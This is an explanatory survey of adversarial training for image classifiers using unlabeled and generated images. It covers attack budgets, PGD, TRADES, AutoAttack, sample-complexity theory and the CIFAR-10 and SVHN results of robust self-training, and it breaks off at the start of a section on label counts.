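# Using unlabeled and generated images to train adversarially robust classifiers

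## What adversarial training is and where extra data enters

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Nowadays it is almost always a neural network. Such a network can be nearly perfect on ordinary photographs and still give the wrong answer when someone changes a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the changed picture an adversarial example. The defense that has held up best is adversarial training, in which the trainer creates adversarial examples throughout training and trains the network on them.

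Adversarial training needs far more data than ordinary training. Since 2019, researchers have met much of that need with images that nobody labeled by hand. They first used real photographs with machine-assigned labels, and later millions of images sampled from generative models. Nearly all the evidence comes from image classification. Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), in *It Is All About Data*, surveyed 77 papers on how data affects robustness and noted that even when a paper's theory is general, its experiments usually use only images.

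### Adversarial examples, budgets and accuracy

Most of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of images that are 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so an image is a list of 3,072 numbers. The attacker may add a small change, δ, to that list, within a limit that the researchers fix in advance, called the perturbation budget, ε. On CIFAR-10, ε is usually 8/255, for pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On the original scale, each number can change by at most 8, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. If a person still sees a cat in the changed image but the classifier labels it a dog, the image is an adversarial example.

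An ℓ∞ budget limits how much the attacker can change any single pixel value. Some experiments instead use an ℓ2 budget, which limits the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the summed squares) and lets the attacker make larger changes to a few pixels.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier gets right. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines robust accuracy as the share that the classifier gets right under every permitted change. The attacker in this setting knows the network completely. The two accuracies can differ greatly. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) lists a CIFAR-10 network with 95.34% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues call resistance to small pixel changes necessary but not sufficient for robustness in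 a fuller sense.

### The training objective

Ordinary training looks for network parameters θ that make the average loss L small, where the loss measures how badly the network's output fits the correct label y of an image x. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside that objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

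The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause on one image within the budget. The outer minimization trains the model to reduce that loss.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The procedure starts at a random point within the budget and computes how the loss changes with each pixel value. It then moves every value one small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any value that has left the permitted range, and repeats. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took 7 steps of size 2 on the 0–255 scale, with a budget of 8, and then made an ordinary training update on the resulting images. Because of the repeated attacks, adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as much computation as normal training, according to Zhang and colleagues.

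PGD could in principle stop at a poor local maximum of the loss and miss much worse perturbations. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of five test images. The maxima they found were far apart but had nearly the same loss, and the group conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Five images are limited evidence, but the conjecture has held up fairly well for networks trained with PGD. Their wide CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of clean images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training.

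TRADES, the loss that most of the later work on extra data adopts, makes this price adjustable. Zhang and colleagues split robust error into two parts. One is the ordinary error on clean images, and the other is the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, where a permitted change can tip them over. Their loss has a term for each:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} D\big(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

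Here f(x) is the list of class probabilities the network gives for x, and D measures how far two such lists differ, usually by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The weight β (the original paper writes 1/λ) sets how heavily training penalizes predictions that change under attack. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with a small network, ResNet-18, raising β from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 87.01% to 81.72% and raised robust accuracy from 44.68% to 50.64%.

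The second term compares the network's output on an image with its output on the attacked version of the same image, so it can be computed without the label y.

### Why the choice of attack matters

Robust accuracy measured by running attacks is an upper bound on the true value, because a better attack might succeed where the tested one failed. A weak attack gives too high an estimate. Mądry and colleagues measured 56.1% for their CIFAR-10 network under a one-step attack, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps.

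Running PGD for more steps does not fix all of its failures. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced the failures of standard PGD to its fixed step size and the usual cross-entropy loss. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to move in. Multiplying a network's raw outputs by a large constant is enough to cause this, without changing any of the network's decisions.

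Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a set of four attacks with all settings fixed in advance:

- a version of PGD that adapts its own step size, with the cross-entropy loss;
- the same procedure with a loss that ignores the scale of the outputs;
- FAB, which searches for the smallest change that flips the decision;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients at all.

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the four attacks on 49 published networks and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of them, with a gap of more than 10 percentage points for 13. For one defense, the cross-entropy attack left accuracy at 89.48%, while the attack with the other loss reduced it to zero. The adversarially trained network from Mądry's group lost only three points, falling from 47.04% to 44.04%.

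Unless stated otherwise, robust accuracy now normally means accuracy under AutoAttack. RobustBench, the public leaderboard run by Croce and colleagues, uses AutoAttack as its standard test, lists any lower accuracy found with a stronger attack, and marks entries that used extra data. It excludes some kinds of classifier, such as randomized ones, on which standard attacks are unreliable. Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, while certification gives a lower bound, often a loose one, by proving that no permitted change to a given image can alter the classifier's decision.

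### The datasets

Five collections recur in this research. The budgets in the table are the usual ℓ∞ ones.

| Dataset | Contents | Training images | Test or validation images | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 classes of animals and vehicles, 32×32 pixels | 50,000 | 10,000 | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 classes, 32×32 pixels | 50,000 | 10,000 | 8/255 |
| SVHN | digits from photographs of house numbers, 32×32 pixels | 73,257 | 26,032 | 8/255 |
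| TinyImageNet | 200 of the ImageNet classes, 64×64 pixels | 100,000 | 10,000 | 8/255 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 classes, full-size photographs | about 1.28 million | 50,000 | 4/255 |

CIFAR-100 has the same number of training images as CIFAR-10 but spreads them over ten times as many classes, which leaves 500 per class.

### The generalization gap and robust overfitting

A network usually does better on the images it trained on than on new ones, and the difference is called its generalization gap. In ordinary deep learning, the gap does little harm. Practitioners train the network until it fits its training set almost perfectly, and test accuracy keeps rising slowly as they do.

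Longer adversarial training can make a network less robust on test data. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes over the training set). Its robust test accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They named this robust overfitting and also found it on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and with TRADES. Early stopping, which keeps the network from the best point in training, brought plain adversarial training level with TRADES. Both methods' scores in that comparison are somewhat inflated, because the best point was chosen using the test set.

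Rice and colleagues also tried several standard remedies for overfitting, and only adding unlabeled images improved on early stopping. Even then, the test results varied widely from one epoch to the next.

Robust overfitting does not always have to happen. In *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) proved that some large networks fit attacked training data almost perfectly and still do well on new attacked images, provided the classes are well separated and the attack budget is suitable. Their analysis also implies that some robust generalization gap is inevitable. The proof constructs these networks by hand, so it leaves open whether ordinary training would ever find one.

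### How a diffusion model makes an image

Most of the generated images in this field come from diffusion models. To train one, researchers add random noise to real images, at strengths from barely visible to overwhelming, and teach a network to remove it. To generate a new image, they start from pure noise and use the network to remove it gradually. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (DDPM; Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) uses 1,000 passes through the network to do this.

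Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, cut the count to 35 with a model called EDM. The core of their sampler is easy to write down. Let σ be the current noise level and D(x; σ) the network's best guess at the clean image behind the noisy image x. A simple step down to a lower noise level σ′ is then

$$x' = \frac{\sigma'}{\sigma}\,x + \Big(1-\frac{\sigma'}{\sigma}\Big)\,D(x;\sigma)$$

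Each step mixes the current noisy image with the current guess of the clean image. The guess starts as a blur close to the average of the whole dataset and sharpens as the noise falls. EDM adds a correction to every step except the last, which is why it needs so few steps.

A class-conditional model takes a class label as an extra input during both training and sampling. Given the label "horse", it should produce a horse, so that label can be used for the image. In an unconditional model, the starting noise determines the class, so the image must be labeled afterwards.

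The usual score for such models is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, from *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). It passes real and generated images through Inception, an ImageNet classifier, and records the activity of a late layer. With m and C as the mean and covariance of those features for one set, and m_w and C_w for the other,

$$\text{FID} = \|m-m_w\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(C + C_w - 2(C\,C_w)^{1/2}\big)$$

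Lower is better. On CIFAR-10 DDPM scores 3.17, and EDM scores 1.97 without class labels and 1.79 with them.

FID compares only averages and covariances, so two sets of images can match on both and still differ in other ways. It ignores labels, so a conditional model that swapped cats and dogs would score the same. It also doesn't penalize copying. The reference set is usually the generator's own training set, and a generator that merely reproduced it would score close to zero. When Ho and colleagues measured DDPM against the CIFAR-10 test set, its FID rose from 3.17 to 5.24, though part of the rise may come from the smaller number of reference images.

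### Where extra images enter

Both training objectives above average over all images the classifier might meet, but CIFAR-10 provides only 50,000 for training. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that robust learning can need significantly more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the training method. Researchers have since supplied additional images in three ways.

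The first of the three to spread uses unlabeled real photographs. In this method, called robust self-training, a standard classifier trained on the labeled set assigns each new photograph a pseudo-label, and adversarial training then runs on both sets together. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) formulates it as a weighted sum of two TRADES losses, one over the labeled images and one over the unlabeled, with the standard classifier's predictions in place of the missing labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, separated robust risk into an accuracy part, which needs labels, and a stability part, which does not. Unlabeled images can improve the stability part, which is the reason to expect a benefit. A wrong pseudo-label does limited damage under the original TRADES loss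 because it corrupts the clean term for that image but leaves the label-free penalty intact.

Generated images can replace new photographs. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) sampled up to 50 million images from class-conditional EDM models, labeled each with the class they had requested, and mixed them with the original images in every training batch. For CIFAR-10, the generator was trained on the same 50,000 images as the classifier, and RobustBench lists such entries as using no extra data. The source of the additional information is therefore much less obvious than with new photographs.

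Pretraining uses the extra images before adversarial training on the target dataset begins. The images affect only the network's starting parameters, so they need not belong to the target classes and, with some methods, need no labels. When Croce and Hein compared 25 CIFAR-10 networks at a perturbation budget of 8/255, a pretrained network by Hendrycks and colleagues ranked third with 54.92% robust accuracy, behind two networks trained on additional unlabeled images.

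## Estimating how much more data robust training needs

Schmidt and colleagues' claim that robust learning needs more examples comes from a classification problem simple enough to solve on paper. Researchers used the same problem, or a close variant, in the first proofs that unlabeled data can help.

### The Gaussian model

The problem has two equally likely classes, y = +1 and y = −1. An example x is a list of d numbers, standing in for an image. Each class has a mean, θ* for one and −θ* for the other, and an example is its class mean plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on every coordinate:

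$$x = y\,\theta^* + \sigma g, \qquad g \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad \|\theta^*\|_2 = \sqrt{d}$$

The condition on the length of θ* means its coordinates have a typical size of 1. A larger σ makes the classes overlap more. The learner has to estimate θ* from n labeled examples.

A linear classifier is enough here. It computes the weighted sum ⟨w, x⟩ and answers with its sign, using the weights

$$w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i$$

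Multiplying each example by its label flips one class onto the other, so w is just an average of n noisy copies of θ*.

To see what an attack does to this classifier, it helps to have its error rates in closed form. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, give them as

$$\text{standard error} = Q\!\left(\frac{\langle w,\theta^*\rangle}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right), \qquad \text{robust error} = Q\!\left(\frac{\langle w,\theta^*\rangle - \varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right)$$

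where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t, and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The attacker's best move is to shift every coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight, which costs the classifier ε‖w‖₁ in total.

Suppose the learner has a single example and σ is a modest fraction of d^(1/4). Every weight is then mostly noise, but the small agreements between w and θ* add up to a signal of about d over all d coordinates. The noise in the weighted sum is random in sign, so it only reaches about σ²√d. The ratio of signal to noise, √d/σ², stays constant as d grows, so one example can give good standard accuracy.

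Under attack, the noise in the weights no longer cancels, because the attacker can exploit every noisy weight whatever its sign. The attack therefore removes about 0.8εσd from a score of about d. Since σ grows with d^(1/4), an attack with fixed ε eventually succeeds as d increases. Averaging n examples divides the noise in each weight by √n, so the attack stops succeeding once n is roughly ε²σ², or ε²√d up to a constant.

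For example, suppose d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, every coordinate of θ* is 1 or −1, σ = d^(1/4)/2 ≈ 3.7, and ε = 1/4. Putting typical values into the formulas gives a standard error of about 0.006% and a robust error of about 19% after one example. After four examples, the robust error is also below 0.01%.

### The bounds

Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for σ up to c₁d^(1/4), the averaging classifier has a robust error of at most 1%, with high probability, if

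$$n \ge \begin{cases} 1 & \text{for } \varepsilon \le \tfrac14 d^{-1/4} \\ c_2\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d} & \text{for } \tfrac14 d^{-1/4} \le \varepsilon \le \tfrac14 \end{cases}$$

Their main theorem is a lower bound that holds for every learning algorithm, linear or not. With σ = c₁d^(1/4) and θ* drawn at random from a standard Gaussian, the expected robust error is at least ½(1 − 1/d) whenever

$$n \le c_3\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

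A classifier that always gives the same answer has a robust error of exactly ½, so with fewer than this number of examples, a trained classifier can do barely better.

In the proof, the learner's best guess at θ* after n examples is z, a shrunken version of their average. If no coordinate of z is larger than ε, the attacker can subtract z from every positive example and add it to every negative one. Given the n examples, both classes then follow the same Gaussian centered on zero, so no rule can separate them, whichever algorithm the learner uses. The logarithm comes from requiring the largest of z's d random coordinates to be at most ε.

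For d = 3,072, √d is about 55 and log d about 8. The theorems leave c₁, c₂ and c₃ unspecified, so these numbers give only a scale. With the explicit constants in the paper's appendix, the result is loose at this size. For ε = 1/4 and σ up to d^(1/4)/32, 222 examples suffice. The lower bound is ε²σ²/(8 log d), which is about 0.05 of an example even with σ as large as d^(1/4), so it doesn't rule out any sample size. The result is still useful for the rate of growth, since at a fixed ε, four times the dimension requires roughly twice the examples.

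The CIFAR-10 perturbation budget of 8/255 can't be used directly as ε in the model, although its value of about 0.031 falls just inside the range where one example is enough. The model measures ε against class means whose coordinates have a typical size of 1, and real pixel values have no such scale. The model also assumes that noise is independent across coordinates, whereas neighboring pixels are strongly correlated.

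### Nearly binary data

The dimension alone does not determine how much more data robust training needs. Schmidt and colleagues showed this with a second model, in which every coordinate is either +1 or −1. The two classes have fixed, opposite patterns of signs, and each coordinate of an example matches its class pattern with probability ½ + τ. The model is meant to resemble MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose pixels are nearly all black or white.

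One example is again enough for standard accuracy if τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4). With the appendix's constant and d = 3,072, a single example gives a standard error of at most 1% if each coordinate matches its pattern about two thirds of the time.

Linear classifiers again pay heavily for robustness. For ε below 3τ, their expected robust error is at least ½ − γ when

$$n \le c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\gamma^2 d}{\log (d/\gamma)}$$

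Linear classifiers can only be robust to an ε of up to about τ here. When τ is near d^(−1/4), the factor ε²d in this bound is therefore at most about √d, the same factor as in the Gaussian model.

A slightly different classifier doesn't need the extra data. It rounds every coordinate to +1 or −1, which undoes any change smaller than 1, and then applies the linear rule learned from one example. So two problems that are equally easy without an attacker can differ by a factor of √d in the number of examples they need when there is one. The rounding step works because its designer knew that the data were binary, and this knowledge replaces the extra examples.

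### Experiments on real images

Schmidt and colleagues then trained networks on random, class-balanced subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and measured accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. For each subset size and attack strength in testing, they kept the best result over several attack strengths in training and several network sizes. On all three datasets, the networks needed significantly more training images to reach a given accuracy under attack than without one.

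SVHN is the most informative of the three datasets because it has more than 600,000 training images, including its extra set. As the training set grew, clean accuracy leveled off well before robust accuracy did. CIFAR-10 is too small to show a plateau. A wide network trained on it classified all of the attacked training images correctly but only 47% of the attacked test images. On MNIST, robust test accuracy reached around 90%, close to robust training accuracy.

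Rounding also helped on MNIST. When the group replaced the network's first layer with a fixed thresholding layer, the network needed significantly fewer images to become robust. The same change made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values.

These curves describe only one way of training, so unlike the Gaussian theorem, they cannot establish a minimum for all methods. But the theorem may not apply to photographs. Schmidt and colleagues suggested that the noise in real images could be much smaller than d^(1/4), or that an algorithm could do well on the particular θ* that corresponds to real images while failing on most others. The design of convolutional networks already reflects some knowledge of images. For deep networks, usable estimates of how many images are needed come from scaling laws fitted to trained models.

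### Replacing labels with unlabeled data

Schmidt's lower bound is on the number of labeled examples. Carmon and colleagues found that in the Gaussian model, the additional examples do not need labels.

The noise level is set to σ² = √(n₀d) so that a given number of labeled examples, n₀, produces a weak but useful classifier. The table lists the guarantees for ε below ½ and d much larger than n₀.

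| Training data | Expected error |
|---|---|
| n₀ labeled examples | standard error at most 1/3 |
| n₀ · 4ε²√(d/n₀) labeled examples | robust error at most 0.1% |
| at most n₀ · ε²√(d/n₀)/(8 log d) labeled examples, any algorithm | robust error at least ½(1 − 1/d) |
| n₀ labeled and n₀ · 288ε²√(d/n₀) unlabeled examples | robust error at most 0.1% |

The last row gives the paper's new theorem. The unlabeled requirement is 72 times the labeled one, but it grows with d at the same rate, and the number of labels stays at n₀ regardless of d.

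The method is a simple form of self-training. The learner averages the n₀ labeled examples to get a weak classifier, gives each of the m unlabeled examples a pseudo-label ỹ, and averages again. Let γ be the share of correct pseudo-labels minus the share of wrong ones. A correctly labeled example contributes θ* to the average and a wrongly labeled one contributes −θ*, so the final weights are

$$w' = \gamma\,\theta^* + \frac{\sigma}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\tilde y_k\, g_k$$

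If a third of the pseudo-labels are wrong, γ is 1/3. The signal is then a third of its full length but still points in the direction of θ*, and a linear classifier depends only on direction. The noise term shrinks as m grows. Wrong labels therefore increase the number of examples needed, since a weaker signal needs more averaging, but they do not change the direction the classifier approaches. The proof allows for γ as low as 1/6. A signal six times weaker needs 36 times as many examples, which accounts for a factor of 36 in the 72. The remaining factor of 2 comes from a loose bound on the noise.

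The pseudo-labels are not independent of the noise, because the weak classifier assigned them using the noisy examples. But the classifier uses only each example's component along one direction. In the other d − 1 directions the noise averages out as usual, and the noise that remains in that one direction is small when d is much larger than n₀.

Unlabeled collections usually contain irrelevant material. Carmon and colleagues modeled this by assuming that only a fraction α of the unlabeled examples come from the two classes and the rest are pure noise. The total number of unlabeled examples needed grows by a factor of 1/α². If half the collection is irrelevant, self-training needs four times as many unlabeled examples as with a fully relevant collection, which means twice as many relevant ones. They also proved that this growth is unavoidable for their procedure.

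The guarantee applies to very high dimensions. The last step of the proof yields an error of 0.1% only when d/n₀ is above roughly 50,000, so it does not cover a CIFAR-10 image even with n₀ = 1. The way errors cancel is also specific to the model, where a wrong pseudo-label only shortens the estimate of θ*. If a real classifier regularly mistakes a certain kind of cat for a dog, more pictures of that kind will not average the error away.

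Two other groups independently reached similar conclusions in 2019. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* proves that, in a simple statistical setting, the number of unlabeled examples needed for robust training matches the number needed when every example is labeled, up to constant factors. Zhai and colleagues, also using a Gaussian mixture, showed that unlabeled data can make robust generalization almost as easy as standard generalization.

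All three results assume a particular distribution of data. *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability* (Attias, Hanneke and Mansour, 2022) removes that assumption. It uses the PAC ("probably approximately correct") framework, which defines how many examples a learner needs to choose a nearly optimal classifier from a fixed family, with high probability, whatever the distribution. With as many unlabeled examples as a fully supervised method would need labeled ones, a semi-supervised method can need arbitrarily fewer labels. Ordinary PAC learning has no such gap in the worst case, so robustness makes unlabeled data more useful.

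As in the Gaussian model, the learner needs fewer labels but still needs many examples. The theorem is much more general than Carmon's, but it gives the number of examples needed by some learning procedure, which may not be adversarial training of a deep network.

### When more data hurts

Two papers that share some authors measure the loss of adversarially trained models on clean test examples. They are often read as evidence against adding data, but neither contradicts the results above, which concern robust error.

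Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, used a Gaussian mixture in which each coordinate j has its own mean μ(j) ≥ 0 and noise level. They trained a linear classifier with the loss −y⟨w, x⟩ and capped the size of every weight at W. Their theorem distinguishes three cases by the strength of the attack:

- When ε is well below the smallest mean, each additional example lowers the clean loss.
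- When ε is just below the means (and the ratio of mean to noise is the same for all coordinates), the loss falls, then rises, then falls again. The rising stretch becomes arbitrarily long as ε approaches the mean.
- When ε is at least as large as every mean, each additional example beyond some number raises the loss.

The objective can be solved by hand. The weight for each coordinate j depends on the average of y·x(j) over the training set. If the average is larger than ε in absolute value, the weight goes to its cap, with the sign of the average; otherwise it is zero. This explains why more data can hurt under a strong attack, where μ(j) is below ε. With few examples, the average often exceeds ε in absolute value by chance, usually with the correct sign, and the classifier gets a useful weight. As more examples are added, the average settles at μ(j) and the weight drops to zero.

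The middle case, where the theorem describes a rise in expected clean loss, is harder to reconcile with this solution. If ε is below the mean, more data makes the average steadily more likely to exceed ε with the correct sign, so the loss should fall throughout. The theorem's description of this case therefore deserves some caution.

Even the strong-attack case has little bearing on image benchmarks. If ε ≥ μ(j) for every j, an attacker can move both class means to the same point, so no robust classifier exists, whereas a person can still recognize a photograph after a change of 8/255. The linear loss is another limitation because it depends on the size of the scores as well as on whether the decisions are correct, so it can rise without any change in accuracy. Min and colleagues did obtain a similar result for the plain error rate, in a two-dimensional model with a step-shaped decision boundary,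 where more data always hurts if the attack is strong, but they described that model as highly simplified and unlikely to suit real problems.

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, compared a robust and a standard classifier trained on the same n examples, again with the linear loss. They studied the difference between the two clean losses. When all coordinates share a mean μ₀ and a noise level σ₀, and ε is below μ₀, the difference grows for as long as

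$$n\,\frac{\mu_0^2}{\sigma_0^2} < \max\big\{1.5,\; -2\ln(1-\varepsilon/\mu_0)\big\}$$

and it eventually shrinks to zero. If ε exceeds μ₀, it grows with every example toward a finite limit. With μ₀ = 1 and σ₀ = 2, the formula guarantees growth up to about 6 examples under a weak attack and about 37 at ε = 0.99. A growing difference does not have to mean that the robust classifier is getting worse. Both can improve while the standard one improves faster.

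Xiong and colleagues found that most formal work on data and robustness relies on simple synthetic distributions of this kind, with assumptions that real datasets do not meet. The experiments in these two papers also stay close to the theory, covering linear regression, support vector machines and Gaussian mixtures but no deep networks. In Carmon and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, a deep network trained with additional unlabeled images had higher clean and robust accuracy than earlier robust networks trained without them.

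## Collecting unlabeled images and assigning labels to them

Carmon and colleagues collected 500,000 photographs with no human labels and used them for robust self-training. Their paper documents every step of the method and tests most of the steps separately.

### The procedure

The photographs came from 80 Million Tiny Images (unrelated to TinyImageNet), a collection of 79,302,017 color images that its makers gathered by typing keywords into image search engines and then shrank to 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labeled subset of this collection, so the remaining images come from the same source as the benchmark. However, most of them show things outside the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and the keywords do not reliably describe what an image contains.

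The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a standard classifier on the 50,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images.
2. Remove every near-copy of a CIFAR-10 test image from Tiny Images.
3. Train a separate selection network on the ten classes plus an eleventh class for everything else, and keep the 50,000 images that it most confidently assigns to each of the ten.
4. Give each of these 500,000 images a pseudo-label with the classifier from step 1.
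5. Train a new network adversarially on the labeled and pseudo-labeled images together, using the TRADES loss with β = 6.

The classifier in step 1 is trained without any defense against attacks because it only labels unaltered images. Standard training gives it the highest clean accuracy, 96.0% on the test set. Semi-supervised learning usually starts with too few labels to train a strong first classifier. Here the labeled images are enough to train an accurate one, and the unlabeled images are needed only for robustness.

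Step 2 prevents the final network from training on pictures that later appear in its test. Carmon and colleagues counted an image as a near-copy if its Euclidean distance to any test image was below 2,000 on the 0–255 scale. This limit is generous, equivalent to a typical difference of about 36 per pixel value. It removed about 13.5 million images, or 17% of the collection, most of which were presumably not copies. Leaving near-copies in can inflate the results. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, a parallel project at DeepMind, Jonathan Uesato, Jean-Baptiste Alayrac and their colleagues at first removed only exact copies of test images from the same collection. When they also removed near-copies, about a million images in all, robust accuracy fell by roughly 0.5 to 2 points across their experiments.

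Step 3 includes an eleventh class because a ten-class classifier has to put every image into one of its classes and can be confident about an image that shows none of them. For the eleventh class, Carmon and colleagues used a million random Tiny Images whose keywords do not occur in CIFAR-10. The resulting network correctly distinguished CIFAR-10 images from other images 93.8% of the time. They chose when to stop its training partly by its accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images, so the test set slightly influenced which images they collected. Many of the images selected as frogs or deer show neither animal, but the group estimated that 90–95% of the 500,000 selected images are relevant. They left the errors in, partly because unlabeled images collected for other tasks would also contain some.

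In step 5, every training batch contains 128 labeled and 128 pseudo-labeled images. Over the 39,000 updates, each labeled image is used about 100 times and each pseudo-labeled one about 10 times. A labeled image therefore has ten times the weight of a pseudo-labeled one, which makes sense because its label is more reliable and the image certainly belongs to one of the classes. The adversarial training took 28 hours on four GPUs.

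### The gain on CIFAR-10

The table shows accuracy at a budget of 8/255. The attack is a version of PGD with 40 steps and 5 random restarts, which Carmon and colleagues tuned against their own network.

| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust self-training, 500,000 extra images | WRN-28-10 | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| TRADES, published network | WRN-34-10 | 84.9% | 55.4% |
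| TRADES with early stopping, rerun by Carmon and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 84.5% | 54.1% |
| Standard self-training, same extra images | WRN-28-10 | 96.4% | 0% |

The rerun is the closest comparison because it uses the same network design, although some training settings differ. The model trained with the extra images scored 8.4 points higher than the rerun under attack and 5.2 points higher on clean images. In standard training, the same images raised clean accuracy by only 0.4 points, from 96.0% to 96.4%. The Gaussian model predicts this pattern, in which the labeled set is nearly large enough for ordinary accuracy but much too small for robustness.

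The extra images also prevented the robust overfitting that appeared without them. Carmon and colleagues tried to get the same effect by altering the labeled images more heavily, using the augmentation methods Cutout and AutoAugment. The better method reached 51.2% accuracy under attack, less than early stopping alone.

The 62.5% figure is probably too high. The DeepMind group developed a stronger attack, MultiTargeted, that tries separately to push an image into each wrong class. Under this attack, other robust networks scored 3 to 8 points below their published accuracies.

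### How much the missing labels cost

The 500,000 Tiny Images have no true labels, so the CIFAR-10 experiment can't show how much better the network would have been with them. SVHN allows this comparison because it has labels for both its core training set of 73,000 images and an extra set of 531,000 easier ones. Carmon and colleagues replaced the extra set's labels with pseudo-labels and compared training on these with training on the true labels. They used a budget of 4/255 because training at 8/255 gave weak and inconsistent results.

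| Training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Core set only | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| Core set, extra set with pseudo-labels | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| Core set, extra set with true labels | 97.5% | 86.4% |

The extra images raised accuracy under attack by 10.7 points, and removing their labels reduced that gain by 0.4 points. Removing the labels also lowered accuracy by less than a point in the paper's certified results.

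This was an easy test for pseudo-labels. The classifier that assigned them was right on 96.6% of test images and mislabeled only 1.6% of the extra images, which were easier. The extra images were also all relevant. The experiment shows that pseudo-labels work nearly as well as true labels when almost all of them are correct.

### Fixed and online targets

Uesato and colleagues called their method unsupervised adversarial training and compared two ways of using unlabeled images. Both ways search for the permitted change to an image that increases the loss the most, but they compute the loss against different targets.

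With a fixed target, a standard classifier assigns a pseudo-label ŷ(x) before adversarial training starts, and the network has to give that label for the attacked image x′:

$$L_{\text{fixed}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(\theta, x', \hat y(x)\big)\Big]$$

With an online target, there is no pseudo-label. The network has to give the same class probabilities for x′ as it currently gives for x:

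$$L_{\text{online}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} D\big(f_{\hat\theta}(x), f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

Here θ̂ is a copy of the current parameters that the update treats as constant. The online loss is essentially the label-free penalty from TRADES. The combined method, UAT++, applies the adversarial loss to all images, using pseudo-labels where true labels are missing, and adds the online loss with a weight of 5.

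Holding θ̂ constant prevents a trivial solution in which the network gives all ten classes equal probability for every image. Such a network never changes its output under attack, so its online loss is zero. When Uesato and colleagues let the update change the target too and used no fixed pseudo-labels, their network learned to give uniform probabilities for the unlabeled images, and its test accuracy stayed close to chance. Carmon and colleagues trained a similar network without holding the target constant and it did not collapse, so the outcome depends on the training details.

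The stability penalty needs no labels, but online targets alone did not give the best results on CIFAR-10. With 4,000 labeled and 32,000 unlabeled images, the online loss improved accuracy under attack by 12.9 points over training on the labeled images alone. The fixed loss did significantly better when there were many unlabeled images, and UAT++ did best, with a gain of about 21.6 points. On SVHN, the online and fixed losses performed about equally well.

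Carmon and colleagues found a similar difference in their full-size experiment. When they applied only the label-free penalty to the 500,000 Tiny Images, the WRN-28-10 reached 56.5% accuracy under attack, compared with 62.5% for robust self-training. They suggested that accurate pseudo-labels help by giving the network direct information about the classes, which the penalty alone cannot provide. They also suggested that a robust network's own changing predictions are a worse target than those of a good standard classifier, because a robust network never reaches high clean accuracy.

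### How few labels are enough

In their tests with few labels, Uesato and colleagues kept the labels for a small part of the training set and treated the rest as unlabeled. The accuracies below are for a 20-step gradient attack with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 (about 2.6/255) on SVHN.

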